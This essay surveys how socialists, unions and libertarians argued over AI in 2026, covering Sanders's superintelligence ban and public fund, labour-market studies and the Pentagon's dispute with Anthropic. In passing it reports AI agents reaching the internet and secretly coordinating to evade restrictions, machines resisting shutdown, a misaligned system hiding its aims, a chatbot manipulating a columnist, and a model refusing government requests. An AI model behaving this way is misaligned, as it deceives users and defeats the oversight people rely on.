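In early 2024 the American socialist magazine *Jacobin* put the extinction argument on its cover. *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), by the journalist Garrison Lovely, opens with eminent men who do not seem to mind the prospect of human extinction. Google's co-founder Larry Page reportedly dismissed efforts to prevent extinction by AI as "speciesist". Richard Sutton, a pioneer of training machines by reward, said that "we should not resist succession". This is a clever opening for socialist readers because it presents extinction as one more thing the rich might impose on everyone else.

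Lovely then uses the critique of capital to strengthen the extinction argument. In the extracts he published as *My Cover Story in Jacobin*, he describes AGI as the worker capitalists dream of, one that needs no wages or bathroom breaks and cannot join a union. Companies will build it for that reason, and the same appeal will make it hard to switch off. By the time an AI could threaten humanity, it would probably be the most valuable thing in existence, and Lovely thinks it might be easier to unplug the New York Stock Exchange. Yudkowsky and Soares explain why a machine would resist shutdown, and Lovely adds that its owners would resist too, perhaps long before the machine could.

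Lovely's left-wing friends tell him that capitalism is the real misaligned superintelligence, which he finds "not exactly reassuring". He thinks the quarrel over extinction and present harms hides a more important division, between people trying to make AI more profitable and people trying to make it more human. He has complained that socialists give up their say by refusing to consider what future systems could do.

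His 2026 book, *Obsolete*, develops the case in terms of political economy. Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), a review of the book, begins with a software engineer who dreads being asked at the office, "Why don't you just give it to Claude?" Claude, Anthropic's model, then solves in minutes a problem that had stumped the team. The engineer's colleagues no longer treat him as an authority, and he feels replaceable. The story makes sense only if the software works, which a good part of the left has doubted.

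Dan Kagan-Kans attacked that doubt in *The left is missing out on AI*, published in Transformer in February 2026. He collected passages from *The Nation*, *The New Republic*, *The New York Review of Books* and *n+1* that describe chatbots as machines for guessing or rearranging words, and he traced the idea to Emily Bender's work on "stochastic parrots". He argues that predicting the next word is less trivial than it sounds, because doing it well across millions of different texts may require a system to represent things about the world. Developers now also train models to give answers people prefer and to work through problems step by step. In autumn 2025, *n+1* wrote that progress was already slowing and would stall. Weeks later, three companies released the models that, in Kagan-Kans's view, made AI capable of changing daily life.

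Kagan-Kans is clearly right about the technology, and *n+1* was wrong, but he is less fair about jobs. He mocks left-wing writers for believing both that bosses want to replace workers with AI and that AI cannot do the work. Both beliefs can be true, because managers often buy things that do not work, and the people they dismissed to pay for them are still out of a job.

Kagan-Kans concedes that the left had reasons for suspicion. The writer Matt Bruenig told him that the technology industry had spent the previous decade fixated on cryptocurrency, which seemed useless for producing anything. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, pointed out that newcomers find it hard to believe executives who say their product might destroy the world and then build it. But Kagan-Kans thinks the main harm of calling AI fake is that it leaves nothing to do except wait for the bubble to burst. Someone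 who expects a crash has no need to think about how to tax, regulate or share out the gains of a technology that keeps improving.

The journalist Brian Merchant answered within about a week, in *Actually, the left is winning the AI debate*. In polls, Americans are regularly more worried than enthusiastic about AI. Coalitions across the country have fought data centres, often successfully, and AI laws have majority support in New York, Colorado and California. The public cheered when actors and screenwriters went on strike in 2023, partly to stop executives from using AI against them. Merchant credits much of this to left-liberal criticism, although he concedes that AI executives frightened many people themselves. He suspects that those who accuse the left of ignorance want to change the terms of the debate.

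Merchant's evidence is about public opinion, whereas Kagan-Kans complains mostly about the left's understanding of the technology. A movement can win a vote against a data centre and still be wrong about what its computers could have done. Merchant himself does not think AI is useless. In a conversation with the Carnegie Endowment, he said it was hardly controversial that AI can write code.

Catherine Bracy's organisation, TechEquity, leads a Californian coalition of more than 40 left-leaning groups that campaign for limits on AI. She finds Merchant's case persuasive but sides mostly with the critics. In *The Critics are Right*, she argues that whether AGI is near "doesn't really matter" politically, because AI is already changing society and the left needs a programme for it either way. She thinks the left is weak on the issue because it talks about algorithmic bias and corporate power,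 while conservatives such as Steve Bannon talk about children, work and what it means to be human. She also complains that AI safety groups, which are better funded than hers, save their harshest criticism for the left.

Her advice makes sense for most of what TechEquity does. Whether a law against automated firing is a good idea doesn't depend on what happens to AI in 2030. But a movement that has to decide whether to support a ban on superintelligence, as the American left did in September 2026, cannot stay neutral on whether anyone is likely to build superintelligence.

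### Sanders's two bills

Bernie Sanders worries about both capitalism and the machines themselves. In the opening paragraphs of his June 2026 newspaper article, *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, he asks the traditional socialist question of who will own and control the future that AI brings. He also mentions a "very real fear" that AI smarter than humans could come to act independently, with catastrophic results.

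Sanders introduced the bill that goes with the article on 18 June. It would impose a one-time 50 percent tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, payable in shares, and put them in a public fund. The threshold is $200 million in annual AI sales, according to Newsday. According to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, a seven-member commission would vote the shares, block decisions that hurt the public and push for ones that help. The president would nominate the members from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. At June's valuations the fund would hold about $7 trillion, and an annual dividend of 5 percent would pay every American a little over $1,000.

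The second bill deals with loss of control directly. Sanders and Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September and unveiled it on 23 September. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. Its main provisions are these:

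- A permanent ban on developing or deploying superintelligence. Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, count any system that matches or exceeds human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that somebody could easily modify to do so. They also count any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.
- A ban on what Casar calls precursor characteristics, which include the ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, to deceive humans or to modify its own functions.
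- A pause in advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has written safety rules. Companies would then submit plans before developing a system and need approval before releasing it.
- Up to 20 years in prison for individuals, and a "corporate death penalty" for companies.
- A foreign policy of seeking agreements, and using export controls, to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world.

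Sanders justifies the ban with an incident at OpenAI. According to a release from his Senate office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, more than 1,000 of the company's AI agents got onto the internet on their own, exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages and worked together to get round their restrictions, and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. The release also lists promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop if their systems outgrew their safeguards, and says none has taken meaningful steps to honour them. Apart from the word "oligarchs", the argument is similar to the one in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

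The definition of superintelligence looks too broad. Software that writes code, translates and drafts contracts as well as a competent professional arguably already matches human performance across a broad range of tasks, and existing models can deceive people. Casar presumably has something narrower in mind, since he says the bill would not pause all AI and Roll Call reports that he is excited about possible medical breakthroughs. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach".

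Some of the bill's support comes from inside the industry. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind who expects the current path to end in "an existential catastrophe for humanity". It also describes the bill as unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

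The two bills fit together less well than Sanders suggests. Investors value AI companies so highly partly because they expect far more capable systems, so if Congress passed the ban, the fund would probably be worth much less than $7 trillion. Sanders cites Alaska as a model for the fund. The state pays its residents a dividend from its oil fund, and its politicians rarely campaign to leave the oil in the ground. If Congress passed only the AI fund, every American would receive a cheque that grew when the companies grew, which could weaken support for a ban.

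## Why do unions put jobs and workplace control before extinction?

Sanders can ask Congress to outlaw superintelligence. Unions lobby too, but their main tools are contracts with employers and strikes against them. A union can bargain with a hospital for nurses' right to overrule software, but the hospital can't guarantee that an AI lab in San Francisco will keep control of its next model.

This goes a long way towards explaining what unions ask for. The AFL-CIO, a federation of 63 American unions with nearly 15 million workers, launched its Workers First Initiative on AI in October 2025. The eight priorities in the AFL-CIO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) include nothing about extinction or loss of control. These four demands are the closest to daily work:

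- **Bargaining over new systems.** Unions and management should negotiate before a new technology arrives. Public agencies should not adopt AI tools that affect work until they have done so.
- **Notice of automation.** If AI removes jobs, or parts of jobs, workers should get advance warning, income support and proper retraining.
- **Limits on surveillance.** Workers should know what data their employer collects about them and how it uses the data, and they should have to opt in.
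- **Human decisions.** A person should review automated decisions, and workers should be able to appeal against those on scheduling, discipline, pay, hiring and firing.

The AFL-CIO also wants measures that most AI safety researchers could support: employer testing of AI systems before and during use, protection for whistleblowers, and serious financial penalties for companies whose systems hurt people.

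Union leaders also use some of the field's vocabulary, but they usually mean something different by it. Liz Shuler, the AFL-CIO's president, joined state labour leaders in Sacramento for a press conference on "the existential risks that AI poses to workers". The AFL-CIO's *Labor Leaders Call on State Governments to Protect Workers from AI* lists those risks as lost or worse jobs, threats to safety and privacy, and infringements of civil and labour rights. In September 2026 the American Federation of Teachers, or AFT (2026), wrote of an "existential threat" to its members' retirement security, meaning a crash in AI investments. Lorena Gonzalez, who leads California's union federation, once said that unregulated AI threatens "workers, the public and humanity", but the rest of her statement was about technology companies that harm workers without accountability. "Existential" is not an absurd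 word for someone whose trade is disappearing, but it would be a mistake to count these statements as support for the extinction argument.

Shuler has called unregulated AI "the single biggest threat to working people of our lifetime", according to the National Press Club's *AFL-CIO's Shuler says AI will be labor's next big battleground*. Presumably she either thinks extinction very unlikely or did not have it in mind. She says unions are "anti-greed" and not anti-technology. She wants Congress to act, but until it does, she expects unions to win what small victories they can through bargaining and strikes.

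### Software that manages people

Unions make alarming claims about workplace surveillance but give few numbers. The AFL-CIO says that monitoring systems can alert managers when somebody says the word "union", and that employers can punish people for not smiling enough or for going to the bathroom. It links this kind of management to stress, injuries and staff turnover, but does not say how many employers do it or how many people it has hurt.

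Shuler cites the AFL-CIO's own four-month survey of more than 1,200 workers. Ninety-five percent said employers should not use AI for hiring, firing or setting pay, and 94 percent said employers should tell workers if AI is monitoring them. These figures measure what workers want and are weak evidence of how many are already managed by algorithms.

Her most disturbing example is an Amazon worker with back pain. She says that an algorithm led the company to refuse the worker a move to other duties, that the worker died on the job as a result, and that colleagues had to work around the body. It is hard to know from one brief account whether a human supervisor would have decided differently.

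But a worker can argue with a supervisor, produce a doctor's note or complain to someone more senior. A right to appeal automated decisions restores some of that recourse. It seems worth having even if bad automated decisions are rare, because it places little burden on employers when the software decides well. The claim that such software injures people needs better evidence. Warehouses set punishing quotas long before language models existed, so researchers would have to compare similar workplaces with and without the software, or the same workplaces before and after they adopted it.

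Human review can also become a formality, as when a manager approves two hundred recommendations in an afternoon. California's legislature passed a bill to stop "robot bosses" from firing people without human oversight, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

### Has AI taken the jobs?

Axios' *15 million workers vs. Big Tech's AI rush* (2025) reported that the AFL-CIO warned of the mass job losses many AI leaders predict when it launched its initiative. So far there is decent evidence that AI makes it harder for young people to get certain jobs, but very little that it has put many people out of work.

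The most detailed American figures come from Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*. They used records from ADP, which runs payroll for other firms. Their main sample covers firms that appear in the records every month from January 2021 to June 2026, which together have between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees. They ranked occupations by how far a language model could take over their tasks and divided them into five groups.

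They then looked at workers aged 22 to 25. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment in this age group fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. The exposed occupations therefore had 19 percent fewer young workers than if they had grown as fast as the others. The same calculation a year earlier gave 15 percent.

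Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Total employment in the sample rose by about 6 percent, and by about 4 percent even in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Employers hired fewer young people into exposed jobs but did not dismiss them more often. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people mostly have AI do tasks for them, and did not appear where people mostly use it to help with their own work.

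Whether AI caused the gap is less clear. When the first version of the study came out in 2025, economists at Google blamed interest rates, according to Fortune (2026). Interest rates now look unlikely to explain the whole gap, since it remains after adjusting for them and kept widening long after they peaked.

Education is a more serious problem. Without adjustments, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation cuts this to 9 points. Adjusting for interest rates and remote work as well leaves 8, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Something other than AI may have hurt young graduates' employment. Or AI may hurt graduates in particular, because it is good at the kind of written, codified knowledge that universities teach, in which case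 adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors do not claim to have measured what AI caused. They point out that some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and that the gap is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys.

French figures look similar. *Generative AI*, a paper by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues that the Banque de France published in October 2026, found that since late 2022 permanent hires of young people had fallen more in the occupations most exposed to AI. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the fall at about 75,000 contracts a year among people aged 21 to 29. But the number of permanent contracts ending also fell, and firms that used AI intensively did not differ significantly from others in total employment.

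The American and French hiring figures are based on how exposed an occupation is to AI, not on whether the employer had adopted it. *AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026) linked firms' answers about AI use in Denmark's official survey to monthly wage records and followed firms that first used AI in 2023. By late 2025, employment at these firms had fallen 11 percent behind its earlier trend, relative to firms that had not adopted AI. The whole gap came from firms with fewer than 100 full-time-equivalent employees, and again it came from reduced hiring, not layoffs. The effect was too small to show up in national employment. Some of these firms may also have turned to AI because they already expected to hire less.

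In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment relative to that of older graduates or of young people without degrees, contrary to what many people expected. They used the US government's household survey for June, July and August 2026, when new graduates look for work. The result was the same when they included people who wanted a job but had stopped looking.

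This does not necessarily contradict the payroll study. A graduate who hoped to write software and now manages a shoe shop is not counted as unemployed, but she is missing from the software company's payroll. A household survey can also miss a modest effect on a small group. The French Treasury (DG Trésor) concluded in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) that research could not yet establish AI's total effect on employment, partly because too little time had passed.

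If the damage comes mainly through reduced hiring, some of the unions' demands would do little to prevent it. Advance notice of job cuts helps current employees, but not a 22-year-old who belongs to no union and whom the company never interviewed. Bargaining over staffing levels might help, and so might the apprenticeships the AFL-CIO wants, if employers still hire people when they finish them. But a union's existing members may be tempted to accept a deal that protects their own jobs and lets the company stop filling junior ones.

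None of these studies shows how more capable systems will affect employment. The most recent payroll figures are from June 2026, and most firms are still working out how to use AI.

### The threat of replacement

An employer may gain from AI software even if it doesn't work. In *The Real AI Threat is the Bubble, not the Apocalypse*, Matthew Scherer argues that corporations use the threat of AI to "bully workers" into accepting harder work, lower pay and less security. A worker who believes a chatbot could soon take her job is more likely to accept a pay freeze, even if the company has tried the chatbot and found it useless.

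Scherer also describes "AI-washing", in which companies that hired too many people during the pandemic, or whose share price has fallen, blame AI for layoffs they would have made anyway. Some companies that said they had replaced staff with AI later quietly rehired them or hired gig workers instead.

AI executives have done a lot to make the threat to jobs believable. In 2023 Sam Altman said that jobs were "definitely going to go away, full stop" (Mills Rodrigo, 2026, *Why Isn’t American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?*). But unions and their allies also repeat such predictions. In autumn 2025 Sanders published a report warning that AI could replace up to 97 million American jobs in ten years. According to Scherer, the number came mainly from ChatGPT, which the senator's staff had asked to go through federal job descriptions. A union can use a prediction like this to recruit members or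 demand a law, but an employer can also use it in negotiations to justify refusing raises.

If the threat were driving pay down, we would expect pay to fall first in the most exposed occupations. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors found changes in employment there but not in base pay, and Bonin and her colleagues found no effect on wages at the Danish adopters. This is some evidence against the pay part of Scherer's charge, but it is not conclusive, because a threat that frightened everyone equally would not show up in a comparison between occupations. Neither study measured how hard people had to work or how secure they felt.

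Scherer is less convincing about the technology. He thinks language models are too unreliable to replace many people, and cites a study in which AI made programmers 19 percent slower. That study tested the tools of early 2025, and models have improved a lot since. His point about bargaining still holds if AI can replace workers, since a threat works at least as well when it is true. His advice that policymakers reject the industry's predictions is sensible if those predictions are false. But if they are roughly right, workers who have heard that AI is a bluff will be less prepared when their employer carries out the threat. They would do better with a contract that specifies who gets the savings from AI.

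Shawn Fain, who leads the United Auto Workers, does not deny that machines can replace people, but he says the working class must get its fair share. Axios' *Unions bash AI as opposition grows* (2026) quotes a speech in which he objects that "a handful of billionaires want all the profits".

### Builders and drivers

Unions do not all have the same interests. In the United States, union members often build the data centres. North America's Building Trades Unions, a coalition of 14 construction unions, announced a training partnership with OpenAI in March 2026 and, in April, a labour agreement for a data-centre campus in Michigan for OpenAI and Oracle. Trade unions such as the electricians' and plumbers' have since joined OpenAI and the investment firm Blackstone in a campaign against moratoriums on data-centre construction, according to *Why unions are split over AI as data centers take off*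 (Bomey, 2026).

Construction unions have good reasons to support data centres. Mills Rodrigo reports that private non-residential construction spending, excluding data centres, was nearly 8 percent lower in June 2026 than a year earlier. In July, data centre spending reached a record $6.5 billion and accounted for all the growth in non-residential construction. A branch of the electricians' union in northern Virginia has taken on hundreds of new apprentices because of this work. Construction jobs end when the building is finished, so members would give up a great deal if they turned down this work to protect office workers they have never met.

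In August the Virginia electricians' political coordinator, Don Slaiman, published an article urging the public to support data centres. Tyler Turner, the president of the Office and Professional Employees International Union, replied in September that labour must unite against data centres because of the technology they make possible. Unions of nurses, professors and flight attendants back the moratorium that Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez proposed, according to Arria (2026), in *The Labor Movement Is Divided Over How to Deal With AI*. With large unions on both sides, the AFL-CIO's leaders have been reluctant to oppose data centres, although much of the public does.

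The Teamsters, who represent many lorry drivers, are trying to keep robotaxis and autonomous lorries off the road unless a human "safety operator" is on board. Peter Finn, a union vice president, told Bomey that the whole point of the technology is to get rid of the driver, and that this makes the public less safe. Chris Urmson, who runs the self-driving lorry company Aurora, answers that driving a lorry is itself very dangerous.

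Requiring an operator protects everyone on the road if the vehicles crash more often than human drivers do, but it mainly protects jobs if they crash less often. Protecting jobs may be a good enough reason for the rule, but then the Teamsters should argue for it on those grounds.

### The teachers' union and extinction

The AFT has been closer to the AI companies than almost any other union, and its president, Randi Weingarten, has also gone furthest in endorsing the warning about extinction. In July 2025 the union launched an academy to train 400,000 educators in using AI. Microsoft is paying $12.5 million of the academy's five-year budget, OpenAI $10 million and Anthropic $500,000, according to the World Socialist Web Site's *AFT President Weingarten’s AI “safety standard” is a corporatist pact with Microsoft* (2026). Less than a year after the launch, Weingarten was calling for restrictions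 on AI tools for students (Sparks, 2026).

On 9 September 2026 she and Microsoft presented a standard for AI in schools, which she called "iron-clad". The World Socialist Web Site, which dislikes union leaders in general, reported several gaps in it. The agreement forbids Microsoft to train its models on student and teacher data, but it does not cover general-purpose products such as Microsoft 365 and Copilot, which schools use every day. School districts get its protections only if they ask, and it expires after two years. The bans on using AI to grade, discipline or monitor students apply to teachers, not to Microsoft. If this description is accurate, she exaggerated in calling the standard "iron-clad" and was unwise to negotiate it with the academy's largest funder.

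Eleven days later, Weingarten wrote in a column that warnings of rogue AI agents that could dominate or even extinguish humanity were "no longer the stuff of science fiction" (quoted in VitalLaw's *AFT president says ‘AI safety must be the priority’*). On 1 December, Weingarten (2026) called in *We Must Keep Humans in Control* for an immediate pause in developing and deploying frontier systems that pose potentially catastrophic or existential risks, until there were enforceable, independently verified safeguards. She also wants to prohibit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their own capabilities without human help.

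It is hard to see how the companies' money could explain this. Altman and Amodei had called for slower development in September, but Weingarten wants the most dangerous work to stop at once, and she says voluntary assurances from companies are not enough. But she makes no technical argument of her own and relies on warnings from scientists and people inside the companies, as most of us have to, so her statement is not independent evidence that the danger is real.

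Weingarten raised extinction in the same statement as the union's concerns about pupils' data, nurses' professional judgment and teachers' pensions. This is fairly natural for a union, because in each case it can argue that a few companies are imposing a risk on people who had no say in it. But she has not applied that argument everywhere she might. Over the summer she said that the AFT did not support a national moratorium on building data centres, so electricians could keep building them while the AI laboratories stopped work.

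## Why do libertarians see AI regulation as the greater danger?

Weingarten wants an immediate stop to the most dangerous AI work. Libertarians ask who would enforce it, and what else the enforcers could do with their power. Many also think AI will turn out less dangerous than people fear, as earlier technologies did, and that people will find and fix its harms faster if developers don't need permission first.

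These arguments come mostly from free-market think tanks, chiefly the Cato Institute and the R Street Institute. Most of their writers accept some rules. For example, Cato's Londoño hoped in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (2026) that the threat of a presidential veto would push Congress towards light-touch rules that address the main concerns.

### Earlier panics

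In 2013 Adam Thierer, now at R Street, described "technopanics" as intense responses by the public, politicians and academics to new media or technologies. Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024) apply the idea to AI in *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*. They list signs of panic in writing about AI: quasi-religious language, constant references to films like *The Terminator*, and calls for sweeping controls with no mention of their downsides. They accept that algorithms can pose real threats and that many critics of AI are levelheaded. But they fear that extreme language will frighten politicians into passing rules that prevent useful inventions.

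Other writers list failed predictions. R Street Institute's *Is AI doomsday another bust?* (2026) begins with the Mayan calendar, which supposedly predicted that the world would end on 21 December 2012. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, from CSIS, a Washington think tank that is not libertarian, calls fear of AI the latest in a series of panics, "all of which have proven to be wrong". Its examples include a 1964 article announcing an age of famine and claims in the 1970s that the earth, which now supports about eight billion people, could not support four billion.

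Lists like these are a good reason to start out sceptical, but they leave out the warnings that came true. British factory inspectors reported the harm from asbestos dust in 1898, and doctors objected to leaded petrol in the 1920s, yet companies went on selling asbestos and leaded petrol for decades. People prevented other disasters by acting on the warnings. In 1974 chemists warned that the gases in spray cans and refrigerators would damage the ozone layer. Governments agreed in 1987 to phase them out, and the layer is now recovering.

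CSIS also lists a pundit's 2019 forecast of the next pandemic's death toll among the failed predictions. Even if the number was wrong, Covid-19 appeared that winter and killed millions. No list of past predictions could include a correct prediction of human extinction, because nobody would be alive to compile it.

The signs of technopanic have a similar weakness. Weiss-Blatt and her co-authors quote Yudkowsky's 2023 proposal that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear war. The proposal is alarming, but he acknowledged that risk. A calm person who shared his view of the danger might also want sweeping controls, so one has to look at his reasons to know whether he is panicking.

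Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a better argument from history in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, though they don't argue from libertarian premises. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building applications and getting people to adopt them. Because adoption is slow, they expect the effects on society to take decades, which would leave time to correct mistakes.

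However, an AI company can use AI in its own research without waiting for hospitals or banks to change their procedures. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the nonprofit evaluator METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. Past panics are a good reason to ask for evidence about AI, but they can't replace that evidence.

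### Trial and error

Nobody can predict everything people will do with a general-purpose technology, so libertarians conclude that society should mostly learn from use. When a product goes wrong, customers complain, leave or sue, and the company or a competitor fixes the problem. If developers need permission first, officials have to guess at harms nobody has seen yet. Officials also have a reason to refuse, because people blame a regulator for allowing a product that kills someone but rarely for keeping one off the market.

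Huddleston (2026) argues in *No, AI Is Not About to End the World* that people have found better ways to handle such concerns than shutting down innovation. In *The AI Future*, Frazier (2026) wants "iterative" governance that respects people's rights, with rules that officials revise as they learn.

Microsoft's Bing chatbot shows how fixing problems after release is supposed to work. In February 2023 the chatbot tried to persuade a *New York Times* columnist to leave his wife. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues recount that Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, said that normally you just "go fix the bug and apologize to the customer". The columnist was unsettled but otherwise fine, and Microsoft restricted the chatbot within days. A licensing office would probably not have thought to test for this behavior.

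Regulatory delay also harms people, but the harm is hard to see. Around 1960, Frances Kelsey of the US Food and Drug Administration refused to approve thalidomide, which caused severe deformities in thousands of children in other countries. The same system made American heart patients wait years for beta blockers that British doctors already prescribed. Kelsey rightly became famous, while most of the patients who died waiting never knew that a drug might have saved them.

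But trial and error works only if people survive the error and can undo it, and after a loss of control they may not be able to do either. A libertarian can answer that smaller failures will come first and that people will learn from them, as they did from the cyberattacks by OpenAI's agents. This is partly right, but a misaligned system might hide its aims while people could still correct it. A long record of good behaviour would then be only weak evidence that the system was safe.

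Suppose advanced AI would prevent a tenth of all deaths, or about 6 million a year. A one-year delay would then mean about 6 million more deaths. Counting only people alive today, the delay would still be worth it if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than about 0.075 percentage points, since 0.075 percent of 8 billion people is 6 million. Someone who agrees with Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 percent should readily accept the delay, provided it really reduces the risk. If developers wasted the year, or a rival country carried on, the delay would lead to deaths without reducing the risk.

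The objection about irreversible errors therefore holds only for the few systems that might escape control. If a hiring program discriminates, a court can order the employer to stop using it and compensate the applicants. Mistakes in most uses of AI can be corrected afterward in this way, and for those uses the libertarians are probably right that a general requirement to get permission would do more harm than good.

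### The power to ban software

Within a week, Thierer and Nicholas Thielman responded to Sanders and Casar's bill against superintelligence. In R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026), they call its provisions some of the most radical in the history of American legislation. They object to the prison sentences, to a pause with no fixed end and to a cabinet department that would monitor and control the technology. They think the bill would damage competition, national security and free speech, and that its foreign policy could lead to restrictions on countries that keep developing AI. They also cite a projection that companies will spend $10.3 trillion on AI infrastructure between 2025 and 2032.

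Thierer and Thielman suggest that the real purpose may be government control, because the ban would shrink the profits that Sanders wants to share. But Sanders could want the ban and still want the profits shared if it fails.

The critics' description of the department's reach is fair. Sanders and Casar say in their own summary that it would monitor frontier systems "at all stages of the lifecycle" and supervise both the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. They compare the prison terms to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

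The bill's wording makes matters worse, as Del Schlangen explains in Reason. It bans any system with even one "precursor" characteristic, meaning one that "could lead to" superintelligence. The first of the six it lists is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. When Sanders and Casar introduced the bill, they said that current models can already automate research to build smarter AI. By their own account, then, leading companies would be breaking the law as soon as it took effect. The ban covers possessing, funding, and deploying such systems, and people could go to prison for reckless or deliberate violations.

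Opposition to a permanent, unilateral US ban is not limited to libertarians. Marcus (2026) opposes one in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, although he wants an AI agency and thinks a temporary pause of several years may be necessary.

The argument about speech is less straightforward. Inserra (2024) makes the general case in a paper for Cato, *Artificial Intelligence Regulation Threatens Free Expression*, and people do use chatbots to write, argue and find things out. There is also a legal precedent from the 1990s, when the American government treated encryption software as a munition and restricted its export. Saunders recalls in *AIPolitics 21* that the mathematician Daniel Bernstein sued, and that a federal judge ruled in 1996 that source code is protected speech. An appeals court agreed in 1999 but later withdrew its opinion to rehear the case.

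A law telling companies which political opinions a chatbot may express would be censorship, but one requiring them to test whether a model can hack into a power station is much closer to a building inspection. The free speech argument is strongest against vague powers that officials could use for either purpose.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In October 2026, Londoño argued in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* that the government's power to punish AI companies has few clear limits and endangers protected speech. His example was the Trump administration's attempt earlier that year to cut Anthropic off from much of its business because the company would not let the military use its models without restrictions.

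The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept its restrictions on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It did not think Claude was reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and it thought existing law did not account for the surveillance AI makes possible.

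On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon's partners. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. These threats treated Anthropic as both essential and a danger to national security.

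Anthropic refused. Trump called it a "radical left, woke company" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth carried out the first threat and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company, even work unrelated to the military.

Two courts have since reached different conclusions. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism. The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memorandum, written after two of its three actions. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings people cannot inspect, and argued instead that it could not trust the company. Lin agreed that the Pentagon may buy from whomever it likes, but said this did not entitle it to ruin a supplier.

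On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law, and rejected the claim of retaliation. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority thought Hegseth could reasonably fear that overly constrained models might shut down during a military operation. This fear has some basis, since a commercial version of Claude refused requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. But Lin found that Anthropic could neither enforce its usage policy by technical means nor see how the military used Claude.

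In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. In late November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree.

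Opponents of regulation have reason to cite the dispute, as the Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *Democracy in Artificial Intelligence* does. If Hegseth had also had the power to deny Anthropic a licence to train models, he could have threatened to use it. A president would be tempted to use a department of AI that answered to the White House against any company the president disliked.

But Hegseth did not need an AI safety law to punish Anthropic. He used powers that Congress had granted for other purposes, so blocking new regulation would not have protected the company. And he punished it for keeping safety limits on its product. Libertarians who see AI safety mainly as an excuse for state control have to explain why the state was so eager to remove those limits.

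In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Gary Marcus argues that people who warned about AI made governments want superhuman AI by describing it as imminent, and that this may partly explain Hegseth's aggression. That is possible, but the facts in Lin's order suggest a simpler explanation. The Pentagon had used Claude for more than a year, Hegseth praised its "exquisite capabilities", and he did not want a supplier to be able to veto how he used it.

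### Oversight with limited powers

The government intervened against Anthropic again on a Friday afternoon in June, when it ordered the company to keep foreign nationals from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic took both offline the same day. Chow (2026) reported in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* that officials had found ways around the models' safeguards, which would be a serious reason. But AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) reported Anthropic's statement that the order did not specify the security concern. Ten days before the order, Trump had set up a voluntary system for vetting advanced models before release. Miller reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) that the Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review.

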